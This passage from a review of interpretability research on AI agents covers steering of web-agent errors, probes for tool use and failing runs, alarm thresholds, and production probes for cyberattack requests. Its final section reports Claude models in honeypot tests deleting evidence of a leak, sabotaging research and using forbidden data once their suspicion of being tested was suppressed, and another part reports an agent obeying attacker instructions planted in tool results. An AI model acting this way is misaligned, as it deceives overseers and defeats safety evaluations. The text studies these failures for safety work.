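| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Steering worked much better at the start of the selector, after the agent had written its thought, than at the end of the prompt. The 85% correction rate therefore comes from a later point than the early warning. At the highest strength, steering ruined nearly every action.

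If these rates held over 1,000 actions, the agent would make 326 errors and 674 valid choices without steering. Steering would correct 85% of the errors, leaving about 49, but it would also turn 7% of the valid choices into errors, adding about 47 for a total of about 96. At strength 20, the total would be about 100, but steering would have caused only 21 of those errors.

A harness could avoid spoiling valid actions by letting the model act normally, checking the action against the list, and steering only when the action is missing. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for a similar check on calls to software tools, in which the system looks up every tool and its arguments before running the call. Such a check is exact and doesn't need the model's activations, so the probe has little use as an alarm for this error. The main reason to study the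 probe is to explain why the error happens.

The steering rates are consistent with a sample of only 41 errors, of which steering corrected 35 (85%). With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%. The 85% is also the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so the rate would probably be somewhat lower in a new sample.

A correction means only that the new action was on the list, not that it was useful. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) shows why this matters in a similar experiment with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. When the model had to write out each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked an action's identifier from a list. But with the list, it tended to pick an entry arbitrarily when it was unsure. In another version, the model could also search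 Google or go straight to a web address. Only 3% of its actions were invalid, but 32% of its attempts to open an address led to a page that didn't exist.

Having the agent pick from identifiers would leave 20 errors in 1,000 actions, compared with 96 under steering, if its error rate carried over to Qwen2.5-7B. It is also much easier to set up, so changing the harness looks like a better practical fix for invalid actions than steering. To show that steering improves the agent's decisions, the researchers would need to measure how many tasks the steered agent completes.

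### Looking for the parts responsible

Earlier research had linked some hallucinations to feed-forward layers that outweigh the attention heads. This is plausible here too, because attention heads bring over information from the list, while feed-forward layers may supply general knowledge about websites. The researchers tested this on steps where the agent had chosen a valid action. They amplified feed-forward layers tenfold and added noise to attention heads, changing one layer or head at a time.

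Changing most parts of the model had little effect. When a change did cause errors, they didn't look like the model's natural ones. Amplifying layer 15, for example, turned one valid selector text into "VA R-1000000000...", which isn't something an agent would look for on a page. The researchers infer that no single part contributes much to the natural errors. But such a large change would probably produce nonsense even if layer 15 did contribute to those errors.

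They then changed several parts at once. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of feed-forward layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of errors but turned 2.4% of valid actions into errors. In 1,000 actions, that leaves 297 of the original errors and adds 16 new ones, or 313 in total. Changing the ten heads where added noise had done the most damage corrected only about 4.5% of errors.

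These results are much weaker than those from steering, and the researchers take this as a sign that the computation is spread across many parts. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because they changed the heads and layers where the selector's text begins, while the 85% came from steering earlier, where the selector itself begins. By the later point in the CarMax run, the model had already specified an input box with particular placeholder text. If no entry on the list began that way, changing heads or layers there could not have produced a valid action.

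Steering at that later point corrected at most 46% of errors and spoilt at least 10% of valid actions. That is still far more errors corrected than with the best change to heads and layers, so the researchers may well be right. But the samples differ too, since the rates for heads and layers appear to come from 528 errors rather than 41. Repeating the tests of heads and layers at the start of the selector, on the same cases as the steering, would give a fair comparison.

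A single steering vector can be effective even if many components contribute to the computation. Dozens of heads and layers might each add a little to one direction in the residual stream, and steering would then override their total without revealing which ones contributed. That would explain why the researchers can correct the error but can't trace its source.

### What in the prompt matters

The researchers next looked for the part of the prompt that caused the error. At steps where the model was about to write "Search", they added random noise to one part of the prompt and measured the probability of "Search". They then restored the clean activations in one place at a time to see how much of that probability returned.

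Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability to 0.33, while adding it to the task description left the probability at 0.67, close to its normal value. With the action list corrupted, restoring the residual stream at layer 27 brought back 0.36. The best single restoration of attention output brought back only 0.075, and the best of feed-forward output only 0.067.

Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so restoring the vector there is almost the same as restoring the output, and the figure of 0.36 doesn't help to locate the error. Adding noise to the list cut the probability by about half, which is more useful but still needs a control, because a list of every action on a page can be much longer than a task description, and more noise does more damage. Adding noise to an equally long part of the page text would show whether the list itself was important.

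The task description may have mattered so little because the model had already written its thought. The agent was looking for a search box because of its task, and the thought may well have repeated that goal. The task could then have affected the action through the words of the thought, which had no noise added to them.

It's also unclear what the model took from the list. Garbling the list made the model less likely to name the invented element, even though the list doesn't contain it. Other entries may have suggested searching, or the model may have needed the list to know how a selector should look. A list of page elements has no obvious replacement like the one in simple tests of factual recall, where researchers can swap "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum" and see the answer change from Paris to Rome.

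The relevant part of the prompt also changes from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same selector text before and could copy it from the record of its earlier actions, so noise over the list didn't change its choice. The noise changed the choice only when the list was the sole source of the text. An average over all the steps would have hidden this difference.

The researchers also looked for relevant features using a sparse autoencoder that others had trained for this model. It had 131,072 features, with about 64 active at each token. The ten features that differed most between errors and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's training on ordinary text, which contains few examples of an agent tracking a goal or committing to a plan.

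That may be true, but the researchers applied the autoencoder only at layer 27, the last layer, because patching had its largest effect there. That was a poor reason to choose it, since a large effect at the last layer was almost inevitable. Layer 17, where steering worked best, would have been a better choice. Comparing an autoencoder trained on agent runs with one trained on text, both at layer 17, would test the researchers' explanation directly.

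### A change of format

The original list was in JSON, which stores each action as a set of named fields. The researchers rewrote it as a numbered list in markdown, a simple plain-text format, and told the model to answer in the same style. They kept the same 300 tasks and the same selectors.

The probes became substantially less accurate in the new format. At strength 40, the best steering vector corrected 58.1% of errors, down from 85.4% in the old format, and still turned 7.0% of valid actions into errors. If the agent made as many errors as before, steering would leave about 184 errors in 1,000 actions, rather than 96. The percentages are consistent with 18 of 31 errors corrected in the new format and 35 of 41 in the old one. The drop is probably real, but with so few cases it could be anywhere from about 7 to 48 percentage points.

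The probes' AUC fell, so the new format did more than shift all the activations by the same amount. The researchers conclude that the direction represents both the format of the list and whatever leads to the error.

The order of the answer could also explain part of the drop in steering's effect. The model wrote the selector before the element's visible text in JSON, but after it in markdown. An agent answering in markdown on the CarMax page might therefore write "Search", naming an element that wasn't there, before it reached the start of the selector, where the researchers added the steering vector.

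The researchers could test this by training a new probe on the markdown runs. If steering with the new probe at the same position corrected about 85% of errors, the old direction was the problem. If it corrected only about 58%, the intervention probably came too late. Either way, a developer who relied on the original vector would have to test it again after changing how the harness lists actions.

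### Building a matching pair of runs

Ordinary activation patching needs a valid action and an error from nearly identical prompts. The agent's natural errors and valid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so the researchers tried to create pairs. They took runs in which the agent's first action was valid, removed that action from the list, and ran the model again.

Aghzal and colleagues report that the model chose another valid action in 62% of cases and invented an element in the other 38%. A website often offers several ways to reach the same page, so an agent that can't click "Shop" might open a menu instead.

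The paired runs also diverged quickly. At the second step, the agent chose the same selector in both runs only 28% of the time. The researchers divided the number of words the two pages shared by the number that appeared on either and got 0.52, where identical pages would score 1. Any difference between the activations could then be due to the different page, the different history or the process that leads to errors.

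At the first step, however, the 38% of pairs that did produce an error look quite usable for patching. Both versions have the same task, page and history, and their lists differ by one entry. Replacing that entry with a dummy of the same length would keep the rest of the prompt aligned. Patching between the two versions could then show how removing one option leads the model to generate another that isn't on the list.

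Such an experiment would explain only some errors. On the CarMax page, the agent invented a search box while a good alternative was still on the list. The cause may be different when the best option has disappeared. The pairs show that the agent can invent an element at its first step, before it has any history, so some of the errors that Aghzal and colleagues call trajectory-level don't need a long trajectory to develop.

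### The assumptions that failed

The study attributes its difficulties to four assumptions behind many interpretability methods:

- A small number of model parts and input positions account for the behaviour.
- The input stays stable enough for researchers to compare one step or run with another.
- The decision happens at one moment, where its result appears.
- The data used to train a probe or an autoencoder resembles the data it will later encounter.

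Agents break the second assumption most clearly, because their actions change their later input. This makes it hard to patch between whole runs, though not necessarily between two versions of one step.

The other three assumptions can fail even when a model isn't acting as an agent. Claude selected possible rhymes at the line break, several words before it wrote one, and researchers could still trace much of the path. An early decision is therefore not a fundamental barrier if researchers look at the earlier tokens. Probes and autoencoders can also fail on new kinds of text when a model is only answering questions. On the first assumption, the component tests suggest that many parts of the model contribute to the error, but those tests made crude changes at a late position.

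The position paper also assumed that everything relevant to the outcome happens inside the model. Live websites violate this assumption too. The later study drops it and defines an error using only the list, so what the website does after an action does not affect the results.

### Combining behaviour and activations

Aghzal and colleagues propose in the position paper that researchers use behavioural tests and correlations to find possible causes, then check those causes by intervening inside the model. For the CarMax error, researchers might rerun the step after rewriting the agent's thought or moving "Shop" to the top of the list. If rewriting the thought prevented the error more often than moving "Shop" did, they could next examine the activations that produced the thought.

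Aghzal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are not enough. Such tests can show that an agent fails and under what conditions, but they may miss rare failures. If researchers knew the mechanism behind a failure, they could monitor it and intervene before the agent acted. Aghzal and colleagues also argue against relying on better training alone, because it can have side effects that behavioural tests don't detect. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code has caused it to misbehave in unrelated situations.

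Both replies describe what interpretability could do if it found the right mechanism. The web agent study found a useful direction but not the mechanism that produces it, so it doesn't yet show that the combination works better than behavioural tests.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the models' prompts, then asked AI investigators to predict what the edits would do. Investigators with tools for reading activations did no better than those who read only the transcript. This is evidence against the value of current reading tools for this purpose, but it is weaker evidence about steering or patching, which change activations rather than describe them.

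Progress also depends on cases where researchers know the right answer. Aghzal and colleagues call for benchmarks that specify an environment, a collection of runs, and the true cause of each failure. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) partly meets this need with runs in which annotators have marked the earlier instructions, observations, tool outputs and memories that contributed to a later action. Researchers can then score methods on how well they rank these causes. The annotations cover causes in the agent's record but don't show how the model used them in its computation.

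Another position paper, *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (2026), argues for explaining the whole system, including how its tools and memory interact with the model. The web agent case partly supports this. Researchers greatly reduced a similar error in GPT-5-nano by changing how the harness presented the available choices, a fix they could not have found by studying the model's weights alone.

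### How far one model can take the argument

Qwen2.5-7B isn't the only model that invents page elements; GPT-5-nano does so at a similar rate. According to the study, even frontier models do it, but the work it cites tested GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were relatively cheap models rather than the most capable of their time. Their weaknesses also differed. Aghzal, Stein and Yao found that Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself most and invented links least often, while 41.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's actions had no effect on the page.

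Even if stronger models stop inventing page elements, changing inputs will remain a problem because of how agents work. The results about heads, layers and features are harder to generalise, because nobody has repeated them on another model or kind of agent. The researchers argue that robots, coding agents and agents that call tools pose the same difficulties, but they base this on how those agents fail, without examining their activations.

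They also acknowledge in the position paper that they tried only some of the available methods and that others might do better. In particular, they didn't make attribution graphs of the errors, though these might also have failed, as they do on most of the short prompts that Anthropic's researchers have tried. It is therefore hard to know how much of the trouble in this study, if any, comes from agents. To find out, researchers could give Qwen2.5-7B a question and a single list of options, with no website or earlier steps, and see whether the same methods explain why it names something that isn't on the list.

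## Predicting tool calls and failed runs from activations

A probe can give useful warnings even if it explains nothing about the model. If it predicted that an agent was about to skip a necessary search or spend another hour on a hopeless task, the harness could pause the run or alert a person. The web agent's probe, which performed worse when the format changed, added little because the harness could check each action exactly. Probes can add more where no exact check exists, but they still have to outperform signals that are easier to obtain, especially a classifier that reads only the text of the run.

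### Whether the next step needs a tool

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two probes of this kind at Barclays. Both use the model's activations from just before it acts. One predicts whether the step calls for a tool, such as a data lookup or a calculator, and the other predicts whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater used runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and tested GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, passed them through public sparse autoencoders at several layers, and trained the probes on the resulting features. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on the activations.

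| Prediction and model | Probe on features | Probe on raw activations | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3% | 81.8% | 51.5% |
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% | 50.9% |
| Risk level, GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Risk level, Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 96.3% | 86.7% |

The last column is calculated from the number of test steps with each label in the feature-probe tests. Most tool calls were low risk, so the feature probe's 90% accuracy is barely better than answering "low" every time. Always answering "low" would catch no high-risk calls, though, while for GPT-OSS-20B the probe caught 49 of 69 and raised only 20 false alerts. The risk labels came from keywords in the tools' names, with tools that send emails, log in or run commands counted as high risk. The harness has the tool's name once the model has written the call and before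 anything runs, so a lookup table would get every label right. The probe's only advantage is a slightly earlier warning, and Tatsat and Shater don't report whether a classifier reading the user's request could give the same warning.

The tool-need labels record what the dataset's reference run did next. When Tatsat and Shater replayed test runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the model's own choices matched these labels on 78.6% of steps, slightly more often than the feature probe's predictions did. The probe could still help where it disagrees with the model. The model skipped a needed tool 343 times, and the probe flagged about 258 of these cases. However, the probe also predicts a tool call on 23% of steps that don't need one. If that rate held in the replay, the probe would have raised about 200 false warnings on steps where the model was right to answer directly, and only a little over half of its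 warnings would have been correct.

On another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the tool-need probes agreed with the labels 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 77.7% for Gemma. The models' published error rates imply that about 88% of those steps needed a tool. Always predicting that a tool was needed would therefore have matched the GPT-OSS-20B probe and beaten the Gemma probe.

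Tatsat and Shater accept that using sparse autoencoders lowers accuracy, consistent with earlier disappointing results for the method, but they keep the features because an auditor can inspect them. Some of the risk features have sensible labels, such as "logging in, accounts, authentication". The leading tool-need features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "high-freq common words, punctuation", from which an auditor would learn little about why the model needs a tool. These labels are consistent with a probe that recognises the topic of a request, which a text classifier could also do.

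Tatsat and Shater tested whether the features matter by setting the highest-ranked ones to zero on ten steps per model. Removing ten features reversed four of the probe's ten predictions for GPT-OSS-20B, while removing 200 reversed one of ten for Gemma. Removing random features had almost no effect. But they removed the features only from the probe's input and never ran the model without them. The test shows which features the probe depends on, as they acknowledge, but does not show whether those features affect the model's decision to call a tool.

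### Labelling steps by where they lead

A probe for failing runs needs examples of steps that went wrong. The final result doesn't identify those steps, because a failed run may contain many good ones. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) first gave each step a reward between 0 and 1, which they estimated from repeated restarts, as Luo and colleagues did for clicks.

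They then had to decide which rewards counted as success. For this they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new case is by ranking it among known cases. It needs a calibration set of steps already known to be successful or failing. For a new step with reward r,

p_s = (successful calibration steps with reward ≤ r, plus 1) / (all successful calibration steps, plus 1)

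p_f = (failing calibration steps with reward ≥ r, plus 1) / (all failing calibration steps, plus 1)

A small p_s means few successful steps did as badly as this one, and a small p_f means few failing steps did as well. Kaur and colleagues label a step a success if p_s is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and a failure if the reverse holds.

Suppose the calibration set has 19 steps of each kind and a new step has a reward of 0.8. If 11 of the successful steps scored 0.8 or less, p_s is 12/20, or 0.6. If no failing step scored 0.8 or more, p_f is 1/20, or 0.05, and the new step counts as a success. If another step has a reward of 0.5, and two successful steps scored 0.5 or less while three failing ones scored 0.5 or more, p_s is 0.15 and p_f is 0.2. That step could plausibly belong to either group, so it gets no label.

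If new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, the method guarantees that it will label at most 10% of truly successful steps "failure" and at most 10% of truly failed steps "success". This guarantee doesn't limit the errors of a probe trained on those labels. A two-way probe can use only the labelled steps, so its accuracy excludes the ambiguous ones, where a warning might be most useful.

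Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, on expert runs in two text worlds. In ScienceWorld the agent carries out school experiments, such as testing whether an object conducts electricity, and in ALFWorld it does household chores. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each step number. Across the four layers they report, probe accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar types of ScienceWorld task, 50% to 100% on new types, and 60% to 95% in ALFWorld.

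These figures probably come from very few cases. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 test steps would produce. With so few steps, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 51% to 91%. Kaur and colleagues don't report how many of the steps were successes or how well a classifier could do from the transcript alone, so it's hard to tell how much the activations contributed.

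They also steered the ScienceWorld agent once per run, at step 3, along the difference between successful and failing activations. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% from picking the best of several sampled attempts and 4.2% and 6.8% from two kinds of further training. They call the result preliminary. A gain this small is weak evidence that the direction represents success, because there was no random-vector control.

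### Hard tasks and failing runs

The probes were already 100% accurate at step 2, which is the ScienceWorld agent's first real move because its first reply is always "OK". Such high accuracy so early is suspicious, because the probes may have been detecting which tasks this agent usually fails rather than whether a run had gone wrong.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, separated the two by studying repeated attempts at the same task. In one of their examples, an agent fixed one software bug in nine of ten attempts and another bug in only one of ten. Suppose a predictor gives every run on the first bug a failure score of 0.1 and every run on the second a score of 0.9. Its AUC over all 20 runs is 0.9, even though it never looks at a run and can't tell a good attempt at either bug from a bad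 one. In general,

AUC_all = w × AUC_same + (1 − w) × AUC_different

where AUC_same compares failures and successes on the same task, AUC_different compares those on different tasks, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In their data w was below 0.1%, so the usual AUC reveals almost nothing about whether a predictor can spot a failing run.

They trained linear probes on activations from two open models, taken after one, three, five and ten turns. Each model had attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The average same-task AUC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, and for the first model they could rule out values above about 0.55. A baseline using only the number of tokens and turns so far beat the best probe on the usual AUC, but it was also close to chance within a task.

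These probes learned from many tasks at once, so they could score well by detecting how hard a task is. A probe trained only to rank attempts at the same task might find more. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor that way on features of the transcripts, its same-task AUC after five turns was still only 0.547. Failures became easier to predict later in a run but were harder to predict in more capable models, which is discouraging for monitoring the best agents.

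The researchers also replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how good a warning would have to be to help. On one set of tasks, stopping runs early solved more tasks only when the predictor's same-task AUC reached 0.84 to 0.93. Using the budget on easier tasks first worked much better than stopping runs with the predictors they had.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had reported more encouraging results from using probes to decide when to abandon runs in TextCraft, a crafting game, and in WebShop. In the best cases, this saved 60.2% and 54.9% of the tokens respectively, while aiming to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. If the probes detect only task difficulty, those savings are still useful, but a classifier given the task description might have saved as much. The paper compared the probes with behavioural signals such as token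 counts, error messages and the model's confidence in its words, none of which describe the task.

The best evidence for reading activations comes from failures that look like successes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that stopped before finishing the job but still gave a fluent reply. Their detector needs no examples of failure. It scores each step by its distance from the average successful run:

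z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h_t is the activation just before the agent acts at step t, μ and σ are the mean and spread of activations in successful runs, and d is the number of values in the activation. A run's score is its highest z_t. In 660 runs, this score had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps and 0.551 for a similar distance computed from the text. A language model asked to judge the runs had an AUC of 0.433, slightly worse than guessing.

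The text score depended heavily on which model played the customer. When GPT-4o did, the text detector reached 0.805 and the activation detector 0.781. The text detector was basic, so a trained classifier might have done better in both cases. After Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with a tool error, leaving only the least visible failures, the activation detector fell to 0.624. All these scores pool different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may account for part of them. On reasoning problems without an agent, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a smaller advantage for activations. A probe scored 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked.

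### From a score to an alarm

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that an operator can find a good alarm threshold. Suppose six of 100 safe runs score higher than every dangerous run, and the other 94 score lower than every dangerous run. The AUC is 0.94, but any threshold low enough to catch a dangerous run also flags at least those six safe runs. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of safe runs therefore can't catch any of the dangerous ones.

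*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for probes that predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out instructions an attacker had planted in tool results. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Other probes, with thresholds set for 10%, raised false alarms in almost 20% of cases, apparently because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

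Setting a threshold also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that false alarms will stay under 5%, an operator needs at least

n = log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 independent safe cases. For a web-browsing agent Gao had only 23, too few to set any alarm.

Gao also compared activations with text, which the other agent studies mostly did not do. For the planted instructions, the text-based monitor caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting, and adding activations reduced this to one. Activations helped more in two settings without agents. In recognising high-stakes requests, they raised the detection rate from 38% to 64%, though the text monitor used only word patterns. In predicting whether a model would refuse a request, they raised it from 61% to 72%, even though the text monitor also used a larger language model's forecasts.

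### When a direction changes its meaning

Thresholds can fail when the mix of cases changes. A worse problem for a probe is that the direction it reads may come to mean something else during a single run. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found this in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied both possible answers, and trained a linear probe to tell the factual answer from the false one. They summed up its performance as a margin:

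margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

where φ is the probe's score. A positive margin means that the probe rates true answers as more factual, and a negative one means that it has them backwards.

In a first test, the user told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. The margin became negative within a few turns. The probe might have learned only to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to make it find a direction that worked in both.

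They then had the model read a long conversation about its own consciousness, and another in which it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but the margin reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The results were similar whether the model or another model had written its side of the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as each took its turn. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, perhaps because nothing in them suggested that the model itself held those views.

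The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78% to zero. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to whatever role the model is playing, which would explain why the argument could reverse them so quickly. In a separate experiment, steering with the same vector sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

This could undermine both agent probes. Tatsat and Shater apply one probe to every step, and its training runs may not include the kind of context that changes what its output means. Kaur and colleagues train a separate probe for each step number, which could correct for changes due to the length of a run but not for changes due to what happened in it. For example, if an agent wrongly records that it has picked up the thermometer, a probe trained on runs where such records were true may wrongly predict success at later steps. Nobody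 has yet shown such a reversal for tool need or task success, though. Lampinen and colleagues tested a small number of unusual conversations, and a routine office task may be more like the general questions, on which the probe still worked.

One response is to describe whole turns instead of single tokens. In a preliminary attempt reported in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. If 60 features are active at each token, a reader would have to look through 30,000 feature activations for a 500-token turn, but only 60 for the averaged version.

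They compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model wrongly said the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. In 77% of cases, a Claude model judged that the averaged features described the whole turn better. The averaged features were less useful for identifying one turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, because ordinary features often capture particular words.

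Averaging makes it easier to follow how a long run changes from turn to turn. It doesn't solve the problem that Lampinen and colleagues found, because it still depends on each feature meaning the same thing in every turn. Averaging can also hide brief signals, which was a serious weakness in probes that Google built for real traffic.

### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed such probes in its public Gemini products. Long inputs and false alarms are problems both for these probes and for probes that detect failing agents.

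The simplest version of the probe scores every token and takes the average. The researchers trained it on short prompts and tested it on prompts of mostly code, typically over 900,000 tokens long, with a harmful request somewhere inside. A request of 1,000 tokens makes up about a thousandth of such an average, and the probe missed 99% of the attacks. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead solved this but gave long, harmless prompts many more chances to trigger a false alarm. The version they selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the informative tokens, and uses the highest average.

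| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Probe, highest window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

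Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. None of the methods was secure against a determined attacker. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

A text-only classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well overall as the selected probe. Its error was 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the probe, on a combined measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, with wide uncertainty around both figures. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt, because it uses activations that the model answering the user has already computed.

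Although the probe takes little compute, its alarms aren't reliable enough to act on alone. If 100 of a million short prompts were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe's result for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to the larger model, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though again the error bars were wide.

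## How suspicion of a test and "desperation" change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does

Google's probes only read activations, but researchers at Anthropic used steering to change two internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5: suspicion that a scenario is a test, and a state they label "desperation". They counted how often the model did something harmful after each change.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects how far anyone can trust a safety test. Before release, developers often put a model in a honeypot, an invented situation in which misconduct looks easy and useful. In one, the model is an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose the leak, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the evidence without leaving a log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful in any of 100 honeypots, but in over 80% of them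 it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The score alone therefore isn't enough to tell how it would behave if it believed the situation was real.

### Subtracting the suspicion

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's account of how it tested the model, describes 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Four came from pairs of short texts. For one of them, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario", did the same for "The following is a real scenario", and took the difference:

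v = h_fictional − h_real

Whatever the two texts have in common cancels out. They then subtracted this vector at every token while the model worked through a honeypot.

Another pair contrasted a hypothetical situation with a current one. The last two pairs both used a description of an AI undergoing testing. One contrasted it with a description of an AI in an ordinary conversation, and the other with no description.

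The other ten vectors were sparse autoencoder features. Over the course of training, four had become more active on safety tests, including "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six, including "Living in a simulation or dream", less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

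Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots. Some of them also led it to misbehave, though this depended on the type of scenario:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, most effective vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
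| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the vectors gave rates between 0% and 5% in the honeypots. The researchers also subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of tests less and caused no harmful actions, which is good evidence that subtracting the chosen features didn't just damage the model. The four vectors from contrasting texts had different lengths, so the random features are a less exact control for them.

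The most striking example came from one of those four, in the leak scenario. The unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and never mentioned a test. When the researchers subtracted the vector for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that suspicion of a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, whereas the unsteered model usually does reason about this when it misbehaves. Anthropic accepts that subtracting the vector may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

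The researchers saw similar effects in longer tests, in which another AI built up a scenario over many turns. When they suppressed "Fake or suspicious content", the model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE", while stating that this violated the policy. In general, the steered model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios but didn't start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

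### What the score of zero was worth

The score of zero therefore depended partly on the model's suspicion. Suspicion probably doesn't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less, even when steered with the most effective vector, than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering. Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. This comparison isn't conclusive, since the steering may not have removed all of the suspicion.

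The 8% and 9% figures are not estimates of how often the model misbehaves in real use. The researchers chose the steering strength that produced the largest visible effect without garbling the model's output, and didn't match it to the model's level of suspicion during ordinary work. Suppose suspicion averages 3 on some scale in honeypots and 1 in real conversations. Subtracting 2 would imitate real use, but subtracting 4 would take the model to −1, which is less suspicious than it ever is without steering. A more informative experiment would measure the level in real conversations and set the activations to that value.

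The vectors may also represent more than suspicion of a test. A model must detect that content might be fake to recognise a fraudulent email, so suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature could make the model easier to mislead about anything. Anthropic's researchers also consider whether their vectors mix awareness of tests with a direction for ethical behaviour. They think this is unlikely because neither the contrasting texts nor the features' labels mention good or bad conduct. Their reasoning is reasonable, though such labels can be incomplete.

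A separate analysis without steering suggests that suspicion has only a small effect. The researchers used 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version mentioned tests too often for the comparison. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the awareness features distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones only slightly better than chance.

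Researchers don't know how the suspicion affects the model's actions. Noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles, without any plan to deceive the testers. Or most of the effect might come from the model writing "this is a test". Researchers could check this by deleting that sentence from the record and resampling from that point, without otherwise changing the activations.

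### The same test on later models

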